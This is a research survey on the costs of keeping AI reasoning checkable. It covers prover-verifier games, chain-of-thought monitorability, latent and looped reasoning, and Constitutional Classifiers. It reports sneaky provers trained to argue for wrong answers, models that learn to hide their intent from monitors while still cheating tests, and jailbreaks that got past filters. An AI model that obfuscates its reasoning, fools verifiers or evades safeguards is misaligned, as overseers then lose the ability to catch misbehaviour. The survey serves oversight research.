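Kim and Lee divide the prover's job between two models. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze its weights. A translator reads the solver's work and rewrites it for the verifier. The game is now between a faithful translator, which is rewarded for convincing solutions that keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky one, which argues for a wrong answer.

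They also change the definition of completeness, so that the verifier has to accept a solution only if it is correct:

if C(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1

A model can be checkable under this definition even if it gets some problems wrong, whereas under the original one, a model with 60 per cent accuracy does not count as checkable on the 40 per cent of problems it gets wrong, however clearly it writes.

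The solver and the translator were both versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was a version of Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee used 16,000 school mathematics problems for training and 1,024 others for the test:

| Model | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 |
| Solver, trained for correctness only | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

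The solver's results with and without its translator differ by a single problem. The ordinary game kept about a quarter of the improvement from correctness-only training, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment.

Separating the translator from the solver removes the loss of accuracy by design, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and training penalises any translation that ends with a different one. On the test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. A program that deleted all the reasoning and printed only the solver's answer would have kept it every time and scored 57.0 per cent accuracy, so test accuracy can't show whether a solution has become easier to check.

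Kim and Lee did not test with human judges. They observe that translations became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but one of their examples suggests that the shortening can go too far. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the problem asks for the total. By round 8, the faithful translator works out that the second day's figure is 126 and then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator also works out 126 for the second day, but gives that as the total. A judge has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

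If a judge rejects correct solutions because steps are missing, users lose those answers, which brings back some of the legibility tax in another form. For example, if the judge accepted 90 per cent of the correct translations, users would get a correct and accepted answer to only 51 per cent of the problems.

The solver was also wrong on 43 per cent of the test problems, and the translator's job is then to present a wrong answer clearly. The reward does little to discourage persuasive errors. When the solver is wrong, a translation that the verifier rates as less convincing than average gets −2. One rated as more convincing than average also gets a negative reward, but with four translations per problem this can't be worse than about −1.7. Training therefore favours translations that are somewhat more convincing than average. Kim and Lee don't report how often the finished verifier, or anyone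 else, caught such errors.

A translation also does not have to show how the solver reached its answer. The prompt asks the translator to follow the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. A valid proof is enough to check whether the answer is right, but someone looking for signs of bad intent would have to monitor the original reasoning.

### A training choice that looks like an inherent cost

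Kim and Lee suggest that the ordinary game may also have gone poorly because the prover had no room to reason before it began its proof. The solver could write up to 2,048 tokens in whatever way helped it find the answer, and the translator could then use up to 2,048 more to write a clear version. The ordinary prover had to work out the answer within the same text that the verifier would score.

A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover write private notes before its proof. If its accuracy then rose to about 57 per cent, the missing notes would explain the loss, rather than the combining of correctness and checkability in one model. Kim and Lee leave this experiment to future work.

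Their ordinary game also differed from OpenAI's in its models, prompts and training algorithm, and they stopped it after four rounds, compared with eight for the translator. In the fourth round, the sneaky prover was still less convincing than the helpful one. The 22.3 per cent result is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI's method would lose on a small model.

The 34.7-point drop in accuracy from the solver to the ordinary game includes the effect of requiring the model to do all its thinking in the solution that the judge checks. The researchers added that restriction, and a developer could drop it, because the judge only needs a solution it can check. The restriction may also account for part of OpenAI's 20-point loss. Nobody has shown that the translated solutions are as checkable as those from the ordinary game, so we don't know how much of either loss would remain without the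 restriction.

### Computation for the second model

The translator is the same size as the solver and has the same limit on length. If it writes as much as the solver, it roughly doubles the computation per answer, an inference overhead of about 100 per cent. The overhead is smaller if the translations are short, and a developer can skip the translator when nobody will check the answer. If people check one answer in ten and the translator runs only for those, the average overhead falls to about 10 per cent.

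The comparison is also less favourable to the translator at equal computation. A developer who didn't need checkable solutions could spend the translator's computation on a second attempt at each problem or on longer reasoning. The solver might then score more than 57.0 per cent, which would widen the gap beyond 0.1 points.

Training also takes more computation. Kim and Lee sampled 16 solver solutions for each of the 16,000 problems, about 256,000 in all, and then trained translators and verifiers over eight rounds, starting from the original models each time. They don't report the total computation used.

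### Harder tasks

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a model to write reasoning that a smaller model could use. They cut off its reasoning at a random point and had the smaller model finish the solution. If the smaller model got the right answer, the larger one received an extra reward. In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed the work of a 7-billion-parameter one. In a further test, both models were from the Llama family:

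| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Correct answers only | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| Qwen, MATH 500 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen, AMC 2023 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Qwen, GPQA | 32.4 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH 500 | 24.8 | 50.0 | 45.0 |

For Qwen, the extra reward improved accuracy on every test, though some of the gains are small. Elsewhere in the paper, the correctness-only score on MATH 500 is 76.8, which would make the gain on that test only 0.2 points. Llama lost 5 points, but when Lee and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers, it scored 63.4 per cent with the extra reward and 59.8 without it. Qwen's accuracy on MATH 500 fell to 74.0 per cent when a Llama model finished its solutions, so the benefit may depend on how similar the two models are. The smaller model added about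 7 per cent to the computation for each training step and no computation to later answers.

This method has no sneaky prover, and finishing a solution is different from judging one. A small model might correct a mistake in the part it receives without reporting it, and still get the right answer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested 12 open reasoning models to see whether those whose reasoning is easier for weaker models to finish are also easier to judge. On competition mathematics, a weak judge generally raised fewer false alarms about a model's full solutions if its partial reasoning helped weaker models find the answer. On GPQA's science questions, this relationship disappeared after they controlled for length, probably because the judges didn't know enough science to check the facts.

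Roytburg and colleagues also report that more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker ones, with a correlation of −0.39. This is weak evidence of a legibility tax because the models differ in many other ways. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The correlation between the models' overall ranks for accuracy and usefulness is only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether the trade-off is inevitable or arises because developers haven't trained for legibility.

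A weak judge can also question the prover. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to GPQA questions in up to 12 rounds of discussion with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6.1 per cent of them, and 9.1 per cent when Sonnet was told that Haiku was a smaller model. Sonnet was following instructions and had not been trained against this verifier, so a sneaky prover trained to fool it might succeed more often.

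*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check mathematical proofs without retraining the model that wrote them. A language model translates the proof into short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks them one at a time. On 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, one run of this method found 66 per cent of the errors that expert referees had identified, compared with 54 per cent when the model read the whole proof at once. The rate of false alarms was about the same.

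The original proof doesn't change, so the method doesn't reduce accuracy. It needs one model call for the translation, one for each module and one to combine the results, and most of the experiments repeated the process up to eight times. The translator must also preserve mistakes, because if it silently corrects one, the checker will approve a faulty proof. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that faithful rewriting is difficult. They used the same model to translate and to check, so the results don't show how much a weaker judge would gain.

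They suggest training models to write proofs in modules from the start, and expect this to add little burden, but they haven't measured it. The right unconstrained baseline is also less clear for proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that models trained only on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and describes a model that learns to write proofs from a trained verifier's feedback. If that feedback makes more of the proofs valid, it improves the model at the task itself, so a model trained without it is a poor baseline for measuring a legibility tax.

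## Keeping the chain of thought readable to a monitor

Developers may have to avoid some kinds of training and some kinds of model to keep the chain of thought useful to a monitor. OpenAI's researchers call what developers give up the monitorability tax, and have used the term in two senses. In a March 2025 paper, the term mainly means the improvement a developer forgoes by not training directly on the chain of thought. In a December 2025 study, it means what a developer gives up by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer.

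### The monitorability score

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a hint. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides the part that depends on the model into legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). A chain of thought in perfect English that leaves out the decisive step is legible but has poor coverage.

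The usual score for a monitor is its true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. Suppose a model relies on a planted hint in 100 runs and ignores it in another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the runs that rely on the hint and 10 of the runs that don't, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of them at random scores 0.25.

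The score does not depend on how common the behaviour is. If one run in 1,000 involved cheating, a monitor with the same two rates would flag about 101 of every 1,000 runs, and on average fewer than one of those would involve cheating. A developer could therefore report a good score and still need many people to check false alarms.

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds. In some, the researchers change something in the model's surroundings and test whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. In others, the model solves a problem that has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one it followed. In the rest, the monitor predicts a property of the output that the researchers can check, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

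### The gain forgone by not training on the chain of thought

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., March 2025) shows that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. The paper suggests keeping strong training pressure off the chain of thought and accepting the resulting loss in performance.

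Their experiment shows that leaving the monitor out of the reward can reduce capability. They trained two agents to repair code, rewarding one for passing the tests and the other for passing them without triggering the monitor. The second agent produced more genuine solutions throughout training. The researchers also used the monitor to reject flagged answers from both agents, and compared how much cheating was still accepted. The second agent did no worse than the first early on, but its rate of accepted cheating began to rise quickly about a quarter of the way through training.

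A developer free to train on the chain of thought would want to take the early gain and stop before cheating rises. Baker and colleagues could see when cheating rose only because they had built tasks on which a program could detect it. Without such a check, the developer would get extra genuine solutions mixed with failures that looked like successes. A benchmark that counted passed tests would score both as capability and so overstate how much capability the cautious developer had given up.

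The developer can instead use the monitor only at run time, discarding flagged answers and having the model try again. This puts no training pressure on the reasoning but can take a lot of computation. Baker and colleagues allowed up to 32 tries per problem, but midway through training the ordinary agent often failed to produce an answer the monitor accepted.

Developers may also want to alter the chain of thought for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour, such as making it follow the company's content rules so that users can see it, or shortening it to save money. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by another model, which removes the first reason but requires some extra computation. They doubt that developers can replace the savings from shorter reasoning as easily. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,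 recommends that developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal. It does not specify how large a gain would justify such training.

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward may not be enough to keep it readable to a monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that training a model only to produce safe-looking outputs can also make its reasoning look safe. The model can carry over the habit from its outputs to its reasoning, and training also reinforces safe-looking reasoning if safe outputs tend to follow it. The paper proposes two changes to training that improve the trade-off between monitorability and task performance. A developer who gives up the gain from training on the chain of thought may therefore also need to spend more on training to keep the monitor effective.

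Developers may also be able to train for monitorability without using a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage improved monitorability in three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. If it leaves capability intact, part of the monitorability tax becomes a development tax.

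### A smaller model that reasons for longer

For the December study, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which mainly determine how much the model writes before answering. OpenAI measured capability as the average pass rate on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and CodeForces (competitive programming problems), and compared the models' monitorability at equal capability.

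A small model at higher effort could often match a large one at low effort, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI's explanation is that a large model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its thinking internally instead of in the text.

Using a smaller model to match a larger one's score can take extra computation, which can be estimated from the size of the models. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens per problem, and one with 10 billion needs 15,000 to reach the same score. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller model uses about 50 per cent more computation in total.

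OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" for a loss of capability. A developer willing to use 50 per cent more computation could instead let the large model reason for longer, and it would then score higher than the small one. The difference in their scores is the capability cost as defined earlier, because both systems use the same amount of computation. OpenAI calls this cost small and says that developers may have to accept it when they use models where the stakes are high.

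The study has several limits, most of which OpenAI acknowledges. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's monitorability was noticeably out of line with the others', perhaps by chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off could differ on unfamiliar work. For example, small models tend to know fewer facts, so a small model that matches a large one at mathematics may do worse on questions about medicine or law.

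The comparison also leaves out waiting time. In the example above, the smaller model has to write 15 times as many tokens, one after another. If it writes each token three times as fast, the user waits five times as long. The exchange is possible only if a smaller model can reach the required score. A developer that needs its largest model's best performance has no smaller substitute and would have to accept a less capable system.

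Follow-up questions may improve monitorability with less overhead. After models had answered, OpenAI asked them questions such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint, with their earlier reasoning still available. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. The monitor needed to see the reasoning behind the follow-up replies, because the replies alone were less informative. A developer could keep the average overhead low by asking only in cases that need a closer look. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

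### Monitorability as a by-product of training

Some ordinary training makes models easier to monitor without any constraint. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined how far this depends on the training data. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on different mixtures of tasks, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. A 32-billion-parameter model served as the monitor. Averaged over both models and three kinds of test, the score changed as follows:

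| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Some losses don't show in the averages. Training the 4B model on science made it much harder to monitor on code and on tests of whether models conceal what they can do. Across runs, capability and monitorability were only weakly related, and in some areas the more capable versions were harder to monitor.

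Instruction-following data gave the largest early gain, but when it was used alone, average capability did not improve steadily as it did with most other mixtures. Combining all four kinds of data avoided this problem, and adding the instruction data afterwards worked at least as well. When it was added afterwards, the 4B model's best score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 without any instruction data, and the 1.5B model's was 0.566, compared with 0.420. But the models given instruction data afterwards trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, so the comparison isn't matched. Taking the best score from each run also favours runs whose scores fluctuate more.

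Xiong and colleagues also found that allowing longer responses during training could reduce the gain in monitorability even when it improved performance. This looks like a small monitorability tax. The result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because OpenAI changed how long finished models reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues changed the response length limit during training.

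They attribute the gains mainly to narrower, more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt. They found less evidence that answers had come to depend more on the written reasoning. If they are right, a higher score may mean that a model mentions planted hints more reliably, but not that it writes out more of the reasoning behind its answers. The "free gift" could then be less useful for catching misbehaviour that doesn't start with something in the prompt.

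### Whether unreadable text does useful work

Reasoning models sometimes write text that nobody can follow. Preventing this makes the models less capable if the text helps them reach better answers, but may not if the text is only a side effect of training.

A 2025 paper by a researcher who writes as Jozdien, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported a great deal of unreadable text from DeepSeek-R1 and argued that models made some use of it. Another writer, nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the R1 experiment with a different hosting company. In both versions, R1 answered 100 GPQA questions three times each, without seeing the answer choices, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was. The table uses nostalgebraist's figures for both:

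| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The 2025 paper reports that 29.4 per cent of responses scored 7 or more, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from the paper's published data. Either way, the illegible text almost disappeared on the new host. On the questions that had produced the least legible reasoning, 78 per cent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent of the new ones. Most likely, the first host was running R1 badly, which damaged both the model's reasoning and its answers.

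Jozdien replied that this was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. The grader had also given high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was merely hard to follow. The R1 results are therefore poor evidence that R1 normally reasons in unreadable text, or that such text makes it more capable.

Jozdien still thinks illegible text may help a model somewhat, even if readable text would help it more. In another of the paper's experiments, with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, a response's legibility had little overall correlation with its correctness. If that result holds for properly hosted models, a developer could keep only the readable responses and lose little accuracy, though it would still have to pay to generate the ones it discarded.

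Another way to test whether unreadable text is useful is to delete it from a finished model's chain of thought and see whether accuracy falls. But this measures how much the model depends on the text it has learned to write, which, as nostalgebraist points out, is different from what the model could achieve if it had to be legible. For example, deleting the text might lower a model's accuracy from 70 to 50 per cent, while the same model would have reached 69 per cent if trained to write readable reasoning. Requiring readability would then reduce accuracy by 1 point, rather than the 20 points lost in the deletion test.

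Some of the other 19 points would be lost because the finished model has had no chance to adapt, as with other constraints imposed at run time. The shortened text is also unlike anything in the model's training data, which can cause errors. And each token gives a model another round of computation, so deleting even meaningless tokens may reduce accuracy. The deletion test can also give too low a figure, because it can't measure what a model might have achieved after much longer training in a language of its own.

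OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which are hard to explain as efficient. A commenter on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that repeating a word is hardly an economical way to reason, and that o3's style drifted because nothing in its training rewarded ordinary prose. That suggests a mild reward for readable language might reduce capability only slightly, although it would put direct training pressure on the chain of thought, which Baker and colleagues advise against.

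### Giving up models that reason in vectors

Developers who keep reasoning readable may give up the most capability by deciding not to build models that reason in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of text. Some researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese". Current language models use vectors internally, but to write a token, they reduce them to one choice from a vocabulary. With 128,000 possible tokens, that choice carries at most 17 bits of information, while a vector of 3,000 sixteen-bit numbers could hold up to 48,000. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists this loss of information among the reasons to expect neuralese models. It also gives reasons to doubt that they will arrive, including that reasoning in natural language may already work so well that moving away from it would take a lot of training.

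Some methods replace the written chain of thought with vectors altogether. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, compared several of these with ordinary written reasoning, using the same starting models and training problems. Their own method, LOTUS, fills 150 positions with vectors and passes them through the model six times before it answers. Accuracy on school mathematics was:

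| Starting model | Written reasoning | Best earlier vector method tested | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

At 3 billion parameters, the earlier method was 9.2 points behind written reasoning, and LOTUS was 1.5 points behind. On three other sets of problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9 per cent and written reasoning 62.1. In these tests, a developer who insisted on readable text would have lost little or no accuracy, but the model would have taken longer. LOTUS reasoned 2.5 times as fast as the written method when the written solutions used compact expressions, and 6.9 times as fast when they used full sentences.

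LOTUS was faster because it works on all 150 positions at once, though it probably does more computation. Its six passes make about 900 updates. A compact written solution rarely has more than six steps, and LOTUS sets aside 25 positions for each, so most written solutions probably need no more than about 150 updates. With the same amount of computation, the written method could make several attempts and might be further ahead. Fan, Svete and Lee timed one problem at a time, which favours parallel work. A company serving many users at once would probably gain less speed.

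The vectors were also partly readable. Fan, Svete and Lee trained them to correspond to written steps, and could recover 70.9 per cent of the tokens in the reference solutions by reading the most likely token at each position. But this method needs written solutions to learn from, so we can infer little from it about what models might do if they developed their own form of reasoning.

The effect of keeping reasoning in text also depends on the task. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that written reasoning is better for exact calculation, while Coconut, an earlier method in which the model reasons in vectors, is better for exploring many paths and scored 97 per cent on a test of this kind. Keeping reasoning in text might therefore reduce performance in planning or search but not in arithmetic.

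### Looped models at equal computation

A less radical change is to run some of a model's layers several times before it writes each token. Such a looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more reasoning between tokens. Whether giving up looping reduces capability depends heavily on which baseline is chosen.

Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, trained a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters and two ordinary models on the same data. One ordinary model had the same number of parameters, and the other needed the same computation per token as three passes of the looped model:

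| Score (%) | Ordinary, 1.4B | Looped, 1.4B, three passes | Ordinary, 3.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| MATH | 54.1 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| DROP | 38.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult questions in many subjects) | 17.5 | 24.3 | 28.2 |
| HellaSwag | 57.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 |

Giving up looping loses 12.4 points on GSM8K if the replacement is an ordinary model of the same size. At equal computation, an ordinary model does slightly better than the looped one in mathematics and reading, and clearly better on the last two tests. Training the looped model also took 1.4 times as much computation. Its main advantage is memory, because it stores only 37 per cent as many parameters.

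Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, reached a similar result by training 116 small models. They estimated how many ordinary parameters a looped model is worth:

effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop

where r is the number of passes. With four passes, the looped part counts for about 1.9 times its actual size but takes four times as much computation. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

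At equal training computation, models with four passes had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than ordinary ones, so their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 5 to 8 per cent higher. The gap was the same size in a larger pair of models, trained with about 20 times the computation of the biggest runs in the main experiments. *CHASE* (2026) also found that deeper ordinary models predicted text best at equal computation, though looped models remained competitive on practical tasks and sometimes did better.

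On this evidence, a developer with enough memory loses little by avoiding looped models. But the evidence comes from small models, and the techniques are still changing. Schwethelm and colleagues found that one modification raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.65. Developers have also put far more effort into tuning ordinary models than looped ones, so these comparisons could understate how much capability developers lose by giving up looping.

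Looping may also help a reasoning model more than it helps other models. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that written reasoning and looping together improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains. For example, if looping alone added 3 points, written reasoning alone added 10 and the two together added 16, a reasoning model would lose 6 points by giving up looping. A test on models that don't write out their reasoning would show a loss of only 3 points.

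### A tax that may grow

In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in its Astra model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the technique is commercially valuable because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report but said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means how much step-by-step work a model can do before it has to write something down. If the report is correct, OpenAI probably found a benefit at large scale that the small public experiments don't show, though the benefit may have been mostly a saving in memory or money.

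Outsiders can't estimate this benefit because they have no matched version of Astra without looping. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow, using a measure of depth that Google DeepMind researchers introduced. These disclosures would help outsiders judge how much monitorability a design loses, but not how much capability it gains.

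Monitorability may decline even if developers avoid new architectures. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity in base models and some architectural changes can let models do more reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also give models more control over their chains of thought. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong link between a base model's perplexity and what its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning.

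Lower perplexity is a main goal of pretraining. If these findings hold, a developer who wants to keep monitorability fixed will have to give up more with each generation, either by using smaller models that reason for longer or by passing up better base models.

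## Filtering requests and answers

Anthropic has published measurements of the extra computation at inference and the false refusals caused by a series of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. The extra computation has fallen from about 24 per cent to about 1 per cent, but false refusals remain common for some biologists and security researchers.

### How a filter scores text

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe two filters, both language models. The input classifier reads the whole request and scores how likely it is to be harmful. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If this exceeds a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

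Users can therefore watch an answer appear as usual, but the system can't take back what they have already read. Sharma and colleagues looked for this problem in 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. In 117 cases, the answer already contained harmful information when the output classifier stopped it.

The classifiers' training data comes from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless topics. The chemical weapons version lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless. A language model writes many example requests and answers for each topic, and the classifiers train on these. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples of harmless topics, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of false refusals.

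Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. With a threshold of 0.9, a filter might catch seven of them and block five harmless requests. With a threshold of 0.5, it might catch nine and block 100 harmless ones. Blocking 95 more harmless requests to stop two more harmful ones may be worthwhile if the harmful requests are for help with chemical weapons, but not if they are for rude jokes.

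Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while holding false refusals below fixed limits on public sets of requests. Developers therefore partly choose a filter's false refusal rate, and the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks the filter catches at that setting. Developers can also reduce false refusals by using more computation. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions while catching the same share of attacks.

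### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It also took a lot of compute to run, because both classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. An improved version covering the same kinds of weapon refused about 1.74 per cent.

The best-known figures come from another filter, which covered only chemical weapons. It used versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku as classifiers to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 per cent, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

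The most heavily tested filter, a prototype, did not have these low costs. Participants in a bug-bounty programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. When Anthropic opened a chemical weapons demonstration to the public in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within a week.

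The 0.38-point rise comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents 19 conversations. Anthropic says in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its blog post about the paper, that the rise was not statistically significant. The paper calculates its error bars as if the refusal rates with and without the filter came from separate samples. If the refusal rate is around 1 per cent, two separate samples of 5,000 can differ by 0.38 points by chance.

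But both rates appear to come from the same 5,000 conversations, and adding a filter to a model can only add refusals. If so, the filter blocked 19 conversations that would otherwise have gone ahead, and the uncertainty is about how well they represent other traffic. The true rate of added refusals probably lies between 0.23 and 0.59 per cent. It would be wrong to conclude from the lack of statistical significance that the filter may have blocked no harmless conversations, though a few of the 19 may have been harmful.

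The 23.7 per cent is a ratio of prices, not a direct measurement of computation. Sharma and colleagues calculated it by applying Anthropic's list prices for each model to the average length of 1,000 requests and answers. The average request was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer only about 600, so nearly all the overhead came from the input classifier reading long requests. Because classifiers mostly read, and reading a token costs less than writing one, the overhead would be a smaller percentage for short questions with long answers.

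### Cascades and probes

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. Tests had shown that judging the two separately missed some harmful exchanges. The new design used 50 per cent more computation than the older one because a larger classifier now had to read the answers.

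They then put a smaller classifier, which needs about a third as much compute, in front of the main one. The small classifier screened all exchanges and passed about 10 per cent of them to the main classifier. Only the main classifier could block anything, so the small one could raise many false alarms without causing refusals. If running the main classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the two-stage cascade takes 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77 per cent of that.

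The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations at one token, w and b are learned, and σ is the function that squeezes the sum into that range. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 operations per token for a probe. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

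One odd token can produce a misleadingly high score, and a single high score is enough to stop an answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens and use a running average in operation.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the main classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted sum of their scores. This works better than either score alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Running the main classifier now takes 0.055 units of compute instead of 1. The cascade took 0.43 units, about 8 times as much, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but a factor of about three comes from a newer, more efficient main classifier, which would have reduced the compute needed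 for any of these designs.

| Filter | Model it guarded | Computation (older design = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe and main classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

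If the older design still added 23.7 per cent overhead, the exchange classifier would add 1.5 × 23.7 = 35.6 per cent, and a fortieth of that is about 0.9 per cent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a similar overhead of roughly 1 per cent on traffic for Claude Opus 4.0. By the conversion used earlier, that is a delay of little more than a day, compared with about a month for the 2025 filter.

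The calculation is approximate, because the rebuilt older design used a smaller output classifier than the 2025 version and the filters guarded different models. Overhead is a percentage of the guarded model's compute, so the same filter adds a larger percentage to a model that uses less compute.

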